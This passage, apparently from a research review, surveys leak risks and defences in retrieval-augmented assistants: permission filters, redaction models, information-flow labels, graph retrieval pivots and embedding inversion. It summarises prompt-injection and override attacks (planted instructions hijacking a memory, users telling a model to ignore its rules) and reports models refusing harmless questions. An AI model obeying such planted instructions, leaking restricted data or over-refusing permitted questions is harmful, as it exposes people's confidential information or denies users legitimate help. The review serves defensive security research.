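With the same instructions in the prompt, one model leaked almost five times as often as the other, so a company that relies on such instructions would need to test them again whenever it changes its model. When users falsely claimed high privileges or told the model to ignore its rules, Llama leaked in 14.0% of cases with the rule in the prompt and in 1.0% with *Permit*.

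These are good results, but they come from two small models and one dataset, which supplied about 3,000 example questions and answers for each permission level. Few companies have a comparable dataset. The method also needs another part of the system to supply the user's correct permission. The researchers offer no formal guarantee and present *Permit* as an addition to ordinary access control.

### Redacting before the model answers

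SD-RAG is meant for documents that mix public and secret facts. The company writes rules in plain language, such as hiding patients' names. The system turns each rule into an embedding and attaches it to the chunks closest in meaning. When a question retrieves some chunks, the system gathers the attached rules and gives the most relevant ones, along with the chunks, to a redacting model. That model either replaces the sensitive words with placeholders or rewrites the passage without them. The model that answers the question receives only the redacted text.

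The redacting model never receives the user's question, so the user cannot use it to tell the model to ignore the rules. Al Masoud and colleagues compared this design with a single prompt containing the rules, the raw text and the question. They scored privacy as the share of relevant rules an answer complies with, and completeness as how much of the permitted information it includes. The single prompt scored 0.50 for privacy, and 0.20 when the user told the model to ignore its instructions and print its context. Redaction with placeholders scored 0.83 without this attack and 0.78 with it. Without the attack, completeness was 0.69 for the single prompt and 0.60 for redaction.

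SD-RAG works in the retrieval layer, but it relies on a language model there, so it sometimes makes errors, unlike an ordinary filter that applies a fixed rule. A similarity search also chooses which redaction rules to apply, and if it misses one, the model won't check the text for the secret that rule protects. The tests used small models and 20 invented articles.

Al Masoud and colleagues assume that nobody has planted instructions in the documents, since such instructions could switch the redaction off. They also give an example of a leak that redaction doesn't prevent. A police database hides the names of people who committed minor offences, and a user who knows that it contains only one John Doe asks what he did. The system answers that a man failed to pay for parking, leaving out a name that the user had already supplied. Each rule hides only the information it describes, so SD-RAG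 would probably leave the three documents about the northern office untouched.

### ARBITER against an exact filter

*ARBITER* adds several model-based checks before and after the search. An input filter uses a description of each role to determine which roles could reasonably ask the question, and blocks the user if their role isn't one of them. The system then adds the user's role to the search text, and the model drafts an answer. A fact checker blocks drafts that the retrieved text doesn't support, and an output filter then checks whether the answer is appropriate for the user's role. Administrators can change a role by rewriting its description, without retraining.

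The researchers tested *ARBITER* on 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which restricts spells by type of character. The correct response to 261 of the 389 queries was a refusal. With its best model, *ARBITER* reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. A static filter that matched the user's role against each spell's tags reached 90–92% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.93–0.94, depending on which model wrote the answers.

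The scores look close, partly because two thirds of the queries should have been refused. A system that refused everything would have an accuracy of 67% and an F1 score of 0.80. The best model's precision and recall imply that *ARBITER* let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden queries and the static filter about 5, while both wrongly refused roughly a quarter of the permitted ones (about 36 and 32 out of 128). In a company, the 18 additional leaks would matter far more than the four-point difference in F1.

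Some of the static filter's errors arose because the models knew the game from their training and could describe a forbidden spell without retrieving it. They could not do this with a company's unpublished redundancy plan. Other errors came from a relevance cut-off that discarded useful documents. However, every spell had a tag that determined who could read about it, so the test provided little evidence of what *ARBITER* could add where no tag exists. The researchers did not measure the delay from the extra checks, and they accept that the error rate may rule the system out for classified documents.

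### Error rates and second checks

Supporters of early filtering reply that a learned rule always has an error rate. Even *Permit*'s 2.5% means 25 leaks in every 1,000 such answers, and persistent questioning may raise the rate. When a filter fails, an engineer can usually find the wrong label or missing check and correct it. When a model gets one question wrong, the error is much less help in predicting which others it will get wrong.

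They can also argue that exact rules cover more cases than the examples suggest. An editor can move the two sentences about redundancies into a separate, restricted document. Tallam proposes rules on which kinds of source an answer may combine, and cites a monitor that tracks which outputs depend on which inputs. The monitor raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. A company could forbid answers that draw on both property records and the staff directory. That would protect the northern office's staff, but it would also stop the assistant from telling a visitor which staff work on the second floor.

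Tallam nevertheless regards the aggregation problem as unsolved in general. Where nobody has managed to write an exact rule, the alternative to a fallible model is no check at all, so the 86–97% that Patil and colleagues' better defences blocked is a large gain. The model's errors also do less harm if it can only refuse. When a filter has already removed everything the user isn't allowed to read, a model that wrongly approves an answer leaves the company no worse off than with the filter alone. The drawback is extra refusals, which Patil and colleagues' results suggest can be frequent.

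This reasoning no longer holds if the company relaxes the filter because it trusts the model. Suppose it opens the directors' minutes to all staff, expecting a redacting model to remove the sentences about redundancies. The model is then their only protection, and in Al Masoud and colleagues' test the answers still broke about one relevant rule in six. That failure rate may be acceptable for a supplier's phone number, but for the redundancies the company would do better to keep the minutes restricted and publish the travel budget separately.

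## The case for securing retrieval and model as one system

Many of the harms described so far, such as the leaked redundancies and the false wiki page, occur only when both layers have a fault. Some researchers conclude that a company should judge its security by what reaches the user or an attacker, rather than by whether each layer passes its own test.

Mu and colleagues conclude that checking the user's identity before the search is no longer enough, because permission checks let through instructions planted in documents that everyone may read.

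Securing the whole system doesn't require trusting the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, is about AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing the rules outside the model. Supporters of early filtering would agree, but their filters control only which text the model receives, while system-level rules also control where that text may go afterwards.

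### What 118 papers on defences measured

Liu and colleagues tested whether a defence's design indicates what the defence protects, using the research literature up to July 2026. They narrowed 8,978 records to 824 full texts, each read by two of 32 annotators. The annotators sorted the 118 papers that tested a defence for RAG by the outcome the main experiment measured, regardless of the defence's stated purpose. Their agreement on the sorting was 0.867, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

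The scheme has seven families of outcome. The table combines two of them, the copying of protected wording and the leaking of personal identifiers.

| Main outcome measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answers that copy protected wording or leak names, phone numbers and the like | 14 |
| Reconstruction of stored documents by other routes | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy bound or a statistical substitute for one | 6 |
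| Blocking of forbidden documents or questions | 26 |
| Proof that a system has used a particular collection | 18 |
| Resistance to false documents and planted instructions, or correct attribution to sources | 47 |

Only 21 papers (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed.

Liu and colleagues then had a program guess each paper's outcome family from the defence mechanisms it used. The program was right for 63 papers (53.4%), while always guessing the largest family would have been right for 47 (39.8%). Watermarks and controls against false documents were predictable, since over 90% of the papers on each measured the same kind of outcome. But 39 papers rewrote or summarised retrieved text before passing it to the model, and their main outcomes fell into six of the seven families. One paper presents such rewriting as a defence against copying,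 another as a way to remove personal data, and a third as protection from false documents.

This is good evidence that a company can't infer a defence's effect from its design. However, the program was given only the type of mechanism, not its position in the pipeline, so the result bears on position only indirectly. A defence can also have effects beyond its paper's main outcome. For example, rewriting tested against false documents may also reduce leaks, but a company would have to measure that itself.

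The tests were often easy to pass. In 51 of the 118 papers, the attacker could ask only one question, and in only 11 could the attacker ask several and adapt to the replies. Only 16 treated an authorised user, such as the human resources manager, as a possible attacker. Of the 118 papers, 108 reported that their defence improved protection. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, a guard that stopped word-for-word copying still let an attacker recover many of the facts.

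### Refusals that change when documents arrive

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that testing a model's refusals before connecting it to a company's documents can give misleading results. They gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, such as requests for help with malware, once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. Another model, trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the answers.

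Adding documents markedly changed the behavior of eight of the 11 models, mostly for the worse. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. An and colleagues found that 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in each case.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
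|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were so rare that about 82% of Llama's unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Sometimes the model repurposed a harmless document. For example, it used a text about how police track cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers are less reassuring because it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given.

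The comparison added documents and also changed the instruction given to the models. An and colleagues suspect that a model's safety training does not cover being asked to summarise sources. If so, the instruction may account for part of the effect.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by giving five open models no documents, random documents, documents on the topic of the harmful question, or documents that contained the answer. All five models responded unsafely most often when the documents contained the answer. With harmless documents on the topic, three models stayed at roughly their normal rate of unsafe responses or fell below it, while Phi-4's rate rose slightly and Qwen 2.5's rose clearly. An and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for some models and not others. Random documents made every model safer, so a longer context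 is not enough to weaken refusals, although part of that safety may come from models failing to find an answer.

How a document reaches the model also affects how harmful the answer is. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models web pages related to harmful requests. Even pages that warned against the behaviour made answers an average of 25% more harmful than they were with no page. Across the same full set of pages, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was slightly higher on average when the model fetched the page and answered in one step (2.66) than when it fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards (2.44).

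Retrieval can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines models that decline harmless questions when the retrieved text includes harmful passages.

These experiments concern dangerous requests, not confidential files, and most of the models are small or dated, so they don't establish that retrieval weakens a refusal to name redundant staff. But they give a company good reason to test refusals with the kinds of documents its assistant will retrieve.

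### Keeping the question from the model that writes

If the risk comes from how the retrieval and model layers interact, a designer can restrict what passes between them. In *Highlight & Summarize*, Cherubin and Paverd (2025) built a system in which the model that writes the answer never receives the question. They designed it for public chatbots that answer from a company's own documents, where the company trusts the documents but not the users. A user might word a question to make an ordinary chatbot promise a discount or do unrelated work.

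After the usual search, a "highlighter" model reads the question and picks out relevant passages. An ordinary program checks that each passage is an exact, unbroken copy from the documents and meets a minimum word count. A second model, the "summarizer", receives only these passages, guesses what the question was and writes the answer.

Cherubin and Paverd used 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in an earlier attack competition to try to make the model call an email tool without permission. An ordinary RAG system did so in 81% of cases and the highlighter in 93%. The full design never did, because the highlighter, though as easy to fool as any other model, could pass on only text from the documents.

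An attacker who knows the design could ask for single words scattered through a document that together make a false promise. The minimum passage length is meant to prevent this, and Cherubin and Paverd give an example where a minimum of five words is enough.

They also prove a limit on the attacker's control. Let P be the set of inputs that the writing model can receive, and let C be the set of outputs that an attacker can obtain with probability at least β by choosing one of those inputs. The probabilities of all outputs for one input add up to 1, so at most 1/β of them can reach β. Therefore

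|C| ≤ |P| / β.

If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 pieces. A document of 1,000 pieces contains fewer than 100,000 unbroken passages of up to 100 pieces. If the summarizer receives one such passage, there are fewer than 200,000 different outputs that an attacker has at least a 50% chance of obtaining.

The limit restricts the number of outputs but not their content. If the search has retrieved the personnel file, one of those outputs can be the list of redundancies, because the highlighter may quote it exactly. The highlighter can quote a false wiki page in the same way. Cherubin and Paverd state that they don't aim to prevent extraction or poisoning, though Liu and colleagues discuss their paper among those on blocking access. A buyer could easily take that zero to mean more protection than it does.

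The most accurate version matched or slightly beat ordinary RAG on two sets of questions, with 95% correct against 94% and 89% against 86%, but it took 8.7 seconds per question instead of 0.8. It also declined only 1% of the questions that the document couldn't answer, while ordinary RAG declined 24%. The design can't carry out tasks that depend on the user's purpose. It could find the number of days in two holiday lists but would not add them up. It also could not draft the human resources manager's note, because the summarizer would have no information about the request.

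### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control lets the model see the request and restricts what may happen to its output. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind called FIDES. Every piece of data has a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. If a model writes y from texts d₁ to dₙ, the label of y is the set of people who may read all of them:

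L(y) = L(d₁) ∩ … ∩ L(dₙ)

The rule is strict because nobody can reliably tell which texts in the context influenced which words of the answer.

Suppose the human resources manager asks for a note to the sales department, and the search returns a chunk of the personnel file and the wiki page about the northern office. The chunk's label is {human resources, directors} and the page's is {all staff}. The draft's label is their intersection, {human resources, directors}. The manager belongs to that set, so the assistant may show the manager the draft. If the manager then tells the assistant to email it to the sales department, a program compares the recipients with the label and blocks the message, whether or not the model obeyed the instruction to leave out names. The manager can still use the file to work on the note, which a stricter search filter would have prevented.

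The same label can block the route through the open folder. When a director asks for a summary of the personnel file, the summary also gets the label {human resources, directors}. If the system keeps that label when it saves and indexes the summary, the permission filter will exclude the summary from the sales employee's next search. The protection ends if the director copies the text into a program that doesn't use labels.

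FIDES also has integrity labels. Anything a model writes from a mix of trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted, and the agent may take an important action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on.

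The rules also blocked legitimate work, because many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules forbid. Without attacks, the basic agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks before the rules were applied and 37.5% after. FIDES completed 52.5% under the same rules.

FIDES does better than the basic agent because it can store untrusted text in a variable. The model that plans the task handles only the variable's name, and a separate model without tools reads the contents. CaMeL, another 2025 system, uses the same idea. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

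Kolluri and colleagues argue that counting completed tasks understates the benefit of agents that use labels. Many agents without labels ask a person to approve every important action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. The group's improved version of FIDES needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

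The evidence is thinner for confidentiality. Costa and colleagues' rules apply before the agent uses a tool, and by default they treat a reply to the user as harmless. But in a RAG assistant, secrets leak mainly through the reply. *SPA* (2026) therefore checks each item's label before displaying it and removes only those that fail.

Strict labels are also too restrictive. If the personnel file is in the context, a draft that says only that the sales meeting is on Tuesday gets the same label as one that names the staff being made redundant. Costa and colleagues describe other researchers' remedy, which is to identify the texts that influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone. Costa and colleagues also allow looser rules for very short outputs such as yes or no. A "yes" can hardly contain a planted instruction, but it can reveal a secret if the question was whether the northern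 office will close.

Labels would not prevent the deduction about that office. The minutes, the wiki page and the directory are all open to all staff, so an answer that combines them is too, and the assistant may tell any employee which colleagues will probably lose their jobs. Wrong or missing labels are another weakness, and Liu and colleagues found that leaks returned when some labels were missing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes SafeFlow, a system in which a model annotates risks and fixed rules then use its annotations. That may help with unlabelled text, but it reintroduces the errors of a learned model.

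### Who is responsible for each check

Critics can object that sharing responsibility for the whole system leaves nobody responsible for a particular check. The search team may expect the model to refuse, the model's developers may expect the filter to work, and both may fail to check who can edit the wiki. Research has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues collected far more attacks on stored knowledge than defences that start there. That imbalance reflects what researchers publish, not how companies divide their work, but it shows that a stage can attract many attacks and little protection.

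A requirement on the whole system can determine which specific checks it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* borrows the principle of complete mediation from earlier computer security work. Under this principle, every request for protected data must be checked against the policy. The checks may run in several places if together they cover every route to the data. Someone has to list the routes to confirm this, and the company can then give each one an owner. One person would be responsible for the labels at ingestion, another for the condition R(q,u) ⊆ A(u) in the search, and another for the labels on drafts and saved summaries.

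The paper applies its principles to 11 real attacks on AI agents. All 11 involved a failure to control where information could flow and violated at least one other principle. In one, instructions in an outside document got into ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Either a check on what could enter the memory or a limit on which servers the app could contact might have stopped this. The cases were chosen for the paper, so they don't show how often real failures involve several checks.

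Even if every check had an owner, no one would catch the deduction about the northern office, because every check would pass. Someone also has to be responsible for the result, testing what a sales employee can learn from the finished assistant and tracing any leak to the stage that allowed it. That person needs the authority to change both the search and the model. Otherwise, the two teams will argue over the test results instead of fixing the leak.

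## Do permission checks keep restricted documents out?

Arceo and Narsing tested a permission check that ran before the system built the context, and it let no forbidden text through. Liu got the same result with an assistant's long-term memory. In both tests, the labels were correct and the check covered every search. Companies can fail to meet those conditions if the check runs too late, labels are missing or wrong, a second search runs unchecked, or copies of the content lie outside the question-and-answer path. Any of these failures can let restricted content escape even when the model follows its instructions.

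### What the 86.1% figure counts

Liu and colleagues cite Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) as evidence that systems which search first and filter afterwards expose unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. This seems to contradict the case for post-filtering.

Whether Namboothiri's 86.1% means that restricted text reached the model depends on when the filter ran. According to the survey's list of results, the figure is a "structural leak rate", which counts unauthorised chunks that the search retrieves. A post-filter always lets the search retrieve such chunks, because it removes them only afterwards. If the filter ran right after the search and worked, the unauthorised chunks would have reached the application but not the model. If it ran on the finished answer, they would have been in the model's context.

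Liu and colleagues don't say which of these Namboothiri tested, but they report that a keyword search found leaked material in answers at rates of 41.3% and 29.5%. Those rates are hard to explain if the filter removed all forbidden text from the context, so at least some of it probably reached the model. But keyword matching can produce false alarms when a permitted document contains the same words.

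Liu's memory experiment is a cleaner test of post-filtering because it counted forbidden items in the exact text given to the model. Three comparison methods, including a post-filter, together produced 180,000 contexts, and none contained a forbidden item. The post-filter also retrieved as much permitted material as the method that checked access first. The test was easy, though, because the post-filter fetched 20 candidates and there were only eight distracting items, too few to crowd out the permitted ones. Arceo and Narsing's post-filter, which was tested on up to 50,000 chunks, lost nearly all the correct results.

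The 86.1% is therefore evidence that an unrestricted search usually ranks some forbidden text near the top, at least when the test questions touch on restricted subjects, not that post-filtering fails. The rate depends heavily on the test. In another experiment that Liu and colleagues review, forbidden context exposure was 3.84% before the defence and zero after it, although 0.04% of sensitive material still leaked into answers.

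Under authorization-first retrieval, as Namboothiri defines it in a separate survey of access failures, the system must determine what the user may read before it defines the set of candidates for the search. A post-filter breaks this rule even if it keeps all forbidden text from the model. The rule is useful because a forbidden chunk returned by the database can end up in a log, a cache or an error message before the filter removes it.

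### Filtering in the application and in the database

A company that checks permissions before documents enter the model's context must also decide which program does the checking. Budigi and Sirigiri's *Beyond Similarity Search* compared two designs. In one, the application searched the embeddings, looked up each result's details in a separate table and merged the two. In the other, a single database query did all of this. The application's filter leaked in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, and the database's filter leaked in none.

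The experiment was a simulation in which the researchers built faults into the application's filter to imitate real bugs. The 0.2% leak rate therefore depends on the faults they chose and is weak evidence of how often programmers make such mistakes. The sample is also small for such a rare event. A system that leaks in 0.2% of queries has about a 13.5% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 queries (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰).

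Budigi and Sirigiri argue that nobody can forget a filter that the database enforces, but their published query includes the tenant and the permitted user as ordinary search conditions, alongside the date and the category. A programmer writing a query for another feature can leave those conditions out. PostgreSQL's row-level security policies avoid this problem for ordinary accounts. The experiment supports the narrower claim that permission logic has fewer places to go wrong in a design with one query than in one that merges results from two.

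A single database also updates a document's details and its embedding at the same time. In the split design, the two updates were an average of 3.54 milliseconds apart, and a search between them could combine old and new data. Neither design reflects permission changes made in Google Drive until the next synchronisation.

### Missing and wrong labels

Even a check in the right place depends on its labels. Suppose the program that copies documents into the index fails to read the personnel file's permissions. The file's chunks then have no labels, and the check must follow a default. A fail-open check admits anything that no rule forbids, so the sales employee can retrieve the file. A fail-closed check refuses anything that no rule permits, so even the directors lose access until someone adds the missing labels.

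Liu and colleagues measured the difference on 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers, with four small language models. In one run they removed 12.5% of the labels, and in another they made some labels wrong. The table shows the share of forbidden documents that passed the filter, and the share from which a model copied at least 20 word pieces in a row. The F1 score measures how closely answers to ordinary questions matched the correct ones.

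| Labels | Forbidden documents admitted | Copied word for word | F1 on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| Some missing, fail-open | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| Some missing, fail-closed | 0% | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

Under the fail-open rule, the filter admitted forbidden documents at exactly the rate at which labels were missing. The models copied from at least three quarters of the admitted documents, so they added almost no protection. The fail-closed rule stopped the leak completely but made answers slightly worse, because it also hid permitted documents that had lost their labels.

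A small rate of missing labels can produce a much larger rate of leaking questions, because each question retrieves several chunks. Suppose the ten chunks closest to a question are all restricted, and each has lost its label with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that a fail-open check admits at least one is

1 − (1 − m)¹⁰

For m = 12.5% this is about 74%, and for m = 1% it is still almost 10%. In practice, a whole document often loses its labels at once, so fewer questions cause a leak, but each leak exposes more of the document.

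Failing closed makes labeling errors easier to notice, an advantage the table doesn't show. A director who can't find the personnel file complains, and somebody repairs the label, but a sales employee who unexpectedly finds the file may not report it.

A permission check can't detect a wrong label. If a personnel file is mistakenly labelled "all staff", the check works as designed and lets every employee retrieve it. A program can count missing labels, but to find wrong ones the company has to compare the index with the original permissions.

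*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) extends the fail-closed rule to content that an AI agent has derived from a database and saved. Its system records each saved item's lineage, meaning every table, column and filter used to produce it. A department may retrieve an item only if it has the right to all the sensitive columns in that lineage. If the system can't establish an item's lineage, it treats the item as though it came from every sensitive column. If it can't find a department's permissions, it refuses access. It also recalculates an item's restrictions when the rules change. The paper proves that data from a forbidden column can't reach a department through saved items, provided every lineage record is complete. That assumption is demanding because a record that omits one source looks just like a complete one, so the fail-closed rule would not catch the omission.

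### When a permitted document leads to a forbidden one

Some systems search twice. The first search compares embeddings, as usual. The second starts from the chunks the first one found and follows links in a knowledge graph to related material. The graph is a network that links each chunk to the entities it mentions, such as people, places, suppliers and systems. The second search helps when an answer is spread over several documents.

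The second search can retrieve restricted documents that the permission check kept out of the first. Suppose the sales employee asks about the northern office, and a pre-filter limits the first search to permitted documents. That search returns the wiki page about the office's lease. In the graph, the page links to an entity called "northern office", which also links to a personnel file chunk listing the posts to be cut there. If the second search runs without a permission check, it follows the two links and adds the personnel chunk to the context.

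*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) calls this a retrieval pivot. It is an example of a confused deputy, the security term for a program with broad rights that uses them on behalf of someone with narrow ones. The graph search can read the whole graph, and the first search gives it a starting point without passing on the user's restrictions.

Thornton defines four main measures. Let S(q) be all the items in the context for question q. An item is sensitive for user u if it belongs to another tenant or if its secrecy level is above u's clearance. Retrieval pivot risk is the probability that a question brings in at least one sensitive item:

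RPR(u) = Pr[S(q) contains an item that is sensitive for u]

Leakage@k is the number of sensitive items in the context. The amplification factor is average leakage with the graph divided by average leakage without it. Pivot depth is the smallest number of links between a chunk from the first search and a sensitive item.

Thornton tested three collections: 1,000 invented documents from four tenants, 50,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron with departments as tenants, and 887 sections of American companies' annual reports with industries as tenants. Nothing leaked in any of them with the first search alone. The table shows how much leakage the graph added, and how the context shrank when Thornton also checked permissions on the graph's results. This second check reduced leakage to zero in all three collections.

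| Collection | Entities shared between tenants | RPR without second check | Average sensitive items | Context size, without and with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 40 | 0.954 | 16.0 | 110 and 56 |
| Enron emails | 19 | 0.695 | 7.1 | 45 and 25 |
| Annual reports | 13 | 0.085 | 0.4 | 39 and 22 |

Pivot depth was always two, with one step from a permitted chunk to an entity and another from that entity to a forbidden chunk. This is because the graphs were built to connect chunks mainly through the entities they mention. A graph with more links between entities could leak at greater depths.

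Even without an attack, 334 of 350 ordinary questions about the invented documents brought in sensitive items. When Thornton planted between 9 and 20 chunks to steer the search, every question did, which was only a small increase. Removing the entities that Thornton had deliberately shared between tenants hardly helped. RPR was still 0.93, because the program that picks out entities also extracts dates, sums of money and common business terms, so two unrelated documents that mention the same date become neighbours. A better embedding model slightly raised RPR on ordinary questions, to 0.994.

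Thornton counts any item from another tenant as sensitive, even if it is labelled "public". In the Enron collection 92% of the emails have that label, so many of the leaked items were probably routine messages that another department could have read without harm. The paper's headline amplification of 160 to 194 times is also partly arbitrary. Leakage without the graph was zero, so Thornton divided by 0.1 instead. Dividing by 0.01 would have made the amplification ten times larger. The plain counts, 16.0 sensitive items per ordinary question and 19.4 per hostile one, are more informative.

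In another respect, the count is too low because it omits the entities in the context, each of which comes with its name, its type and three of its relations to other things. Thornton leaves them out because they belong to no tenant. But if the graph contains a relation extracted from the personnel file, such as that the northern office "is affected by" a redundancy programme, that relation can reveal the plan even when the context contains no chunk of the file.

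#### Checking at every hop

For each item v that the graph search reaches, the second check requires

tenant(v) = tenant(u) and secrecy(v) ≤ clearance(u)

Thornton calls this per-hop authorization. It added less than a millisecond and stopped every attack Thornton tried, including some designed with the check in mind.

Despite its name, Thornton's version is a post-filter on the graph. It lets the search run freely and then filters everything found, instead of checking at each step. Entities have no tenant, so they fail the check. Thornton's version removes them from the context but keeps the permitted chunks that the search reached through them, which is why the model still received 56 items instead of the 10 from the first search. If a company checked at each hop and stopped at the first failure, the search would halt at the entities and find few of those extra chunks. Both versions prevent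 the leak, but checking at each hop loses most of the benefit of having a graph.

Thornton suggests a better rule but doesn't test it. Each entity would have a list of the tenants whose documents mention it. The search could pass through an entity if the user's tenant was on the list, and would check permissions again at the next chunk. A company using this rule would also need to label the relations, for the reason given above.

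Limiting the second search to 25 items also stopped the leaks, without any permission check. Entities one link away probably used up the limit before the search reached chunks two links away. This protection is unreliable, because an engineer who raises the limit to improve answers would bring the leaks back without changing any security setting.

Accounts conflict on how well the check works when labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues cite Thornton's paper as showing that such systems remain vulnerable when 5–10% of labels are corrupted. Thornton reports no leakage when up to 5% of secrecy labels were wrong, and explains that the tenant labels, which stayed correct, provided most of the protection. Thornton's account of the result is more reliable, but the test was mild. Errors in the tenant labels would matter more, as would a personnel file wrongly marked "public" in a company that treats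 all its staff as one tenant.

### Getting the text from the database

Permission checks control what reaches the model, but the index is also stored as files on a server, with backups and administrators. Someone with access to those files doesn't need the assistant to get at restricted content.

The simplest way to reach restricted documents is through a misconfigured database. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, calls this an overlooked risk and notes that weak login checks or careless permissions can let outsiders read stored chunks and embeddings directly. If the chunks are stored in plain text, an intruder can read the documents without any further technique.

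Some companies therefore keep the text elsewhere and store only embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers, in the search database, perhaps with an outside provider. An attacker who steals the embeddings can still turn them back into text, a technique called embedding inversion. Vec2Text, a widely used inversion program, guesses the text, embeds its guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess, repeating the process many times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that access rules on the source text don't protect the embeddings. It recommends giving the vector database its own permissions and network protection, and separately securing the table that links each embedding to its document.

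In one experiment that Liu and colleagues review, Vec2Text's reconstructions scored 83 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 100. Encrypting the embeddings in a way that preserves the distances between them, so that search still works, reduced the score to 12. Such results depend on the attacker's program as much as on the defence. Vec2Text recovered almost nothing from unprotected clinical notes, scoring 0.009 out of 1 on a similar measure called ROUGE-L, because it wasn't suited to medical language. An attacker could train a program on medical text, so a hospital shouldn't treat that low score as evidence that its notes are safe.

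Deleting a document doesn't necessarily remove its embedding. Removing an embedding from a linked index would break the paths that other searches follow, so the database may instead mark it as deleted and leave it out of results. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered text from embeddings marked this way. The recovered text was far from a full copy (ROUGE-L score of 0.207), but a partial reconstruction of the personnel file could include a name and a date.

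Chakraborttii and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by encrypting the embeddings with keys that change periodically, which makes old embeddings unreadable. Without such encryption, a company that promises to erase a former employee's data should check when its database last rebuilt the index. The company can't tell this from search results, because the deleted embedding never appears in them.

Encryption also leaves some information exposed, because the server has to follow links through the index and return records to answer a question. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which a server recovered 18.3% of the links between documents by observing the paths it followed, without reading any embeddings. Hiding the paths cut this to 6.8%, but the search then missed more relevant documents.

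*More Than You Expect!* (2026) found a related leak in encrypted search across four datasets. Records that the server often returns together tend to cover similar subjects. An observer who knows that one record is the company's published redundancy policy can therefore guess the subject of an unknown record that keeps appearing with it.

These attacks require access to the server, its backups or its traffic, which an ordinary employee doesn't have. A permission check on questions doesn't stop people who have that access, such as a hosting provider or an intruder with an administrator's password. Encrypting the embeddings also doesn't stop the assistant from quoting a chunk it has retrieved.

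### What the results reveal about hidden documents

Employees without special access can sometimes learn about restricted documents from the order in which a search returns permitted ones. *Privacy Conductor* warns that this order can reveal information if the system ranks documents before it checks permissions.

With post-filtering, the number of results can also reveal that restricted documents exist. Suppose the system always fetches the ten closest chunks, removes the forbidden ones and shows the rest as sources. A sales employee gets ten sources when asking about the travel policy, but only two when asking about closing the northern office. The other eight chunks must have been forbidden, so the company evidently has restricted material on the subject. By trying the names of different offices, the employee could work out which one the material is about. Colleagues with different permissions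 could learn more by comparing their results.

Keyword search has a less obvious leak. It usually gives more weight to rare words, with a formula such as

weight = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of chunks in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose an index has 10,000 chunks and "redundancy" appears in 10 that all staff may read. The weight is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. If 90 restricted chunks also contain the word, the weight falls to ln(100) ≈ 4.6. Every permitted document that mentions redundancy then gets a lower score because of documents that the employee can't see.

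In both examples, the confidentiality condition R(q,u) ⊆ A(u) holds if R(q,u) includes only the documents that pass the filter. The condition limits which documents reach the context but doesn't rule out other signals. How much the user can learn from these depends on what the assistant displays. A search engine may show scores and the number of hits. Many assistants show only an answer and a few sources, so the signals are weaker and noisier. However, answers still change with the retrieved text, and a patient user can ask many questions.

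If the system filters first, it fills its ten places with permitted chunks whenever it can, which removes the gap in the number of results. The word counts need a separate fix, because filtering the results doesn't change how the index calculates its weights. A separate index for each tenant avoids both problems between tenants, but uses more storage.

*Privacy Conductor* specifies an order of steps that would avoid ranking restricted content. The system identifies candidate documents, checks permissions using only their labels and relations, and then fetches the text of those that pass. However, its evaluation applied the permission rule directly to every pair of user and document. This tests whether the rule decides correctly, but not whether the results of a complete search built around it reveal restricted information.

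### The Copilot bug of early 2026

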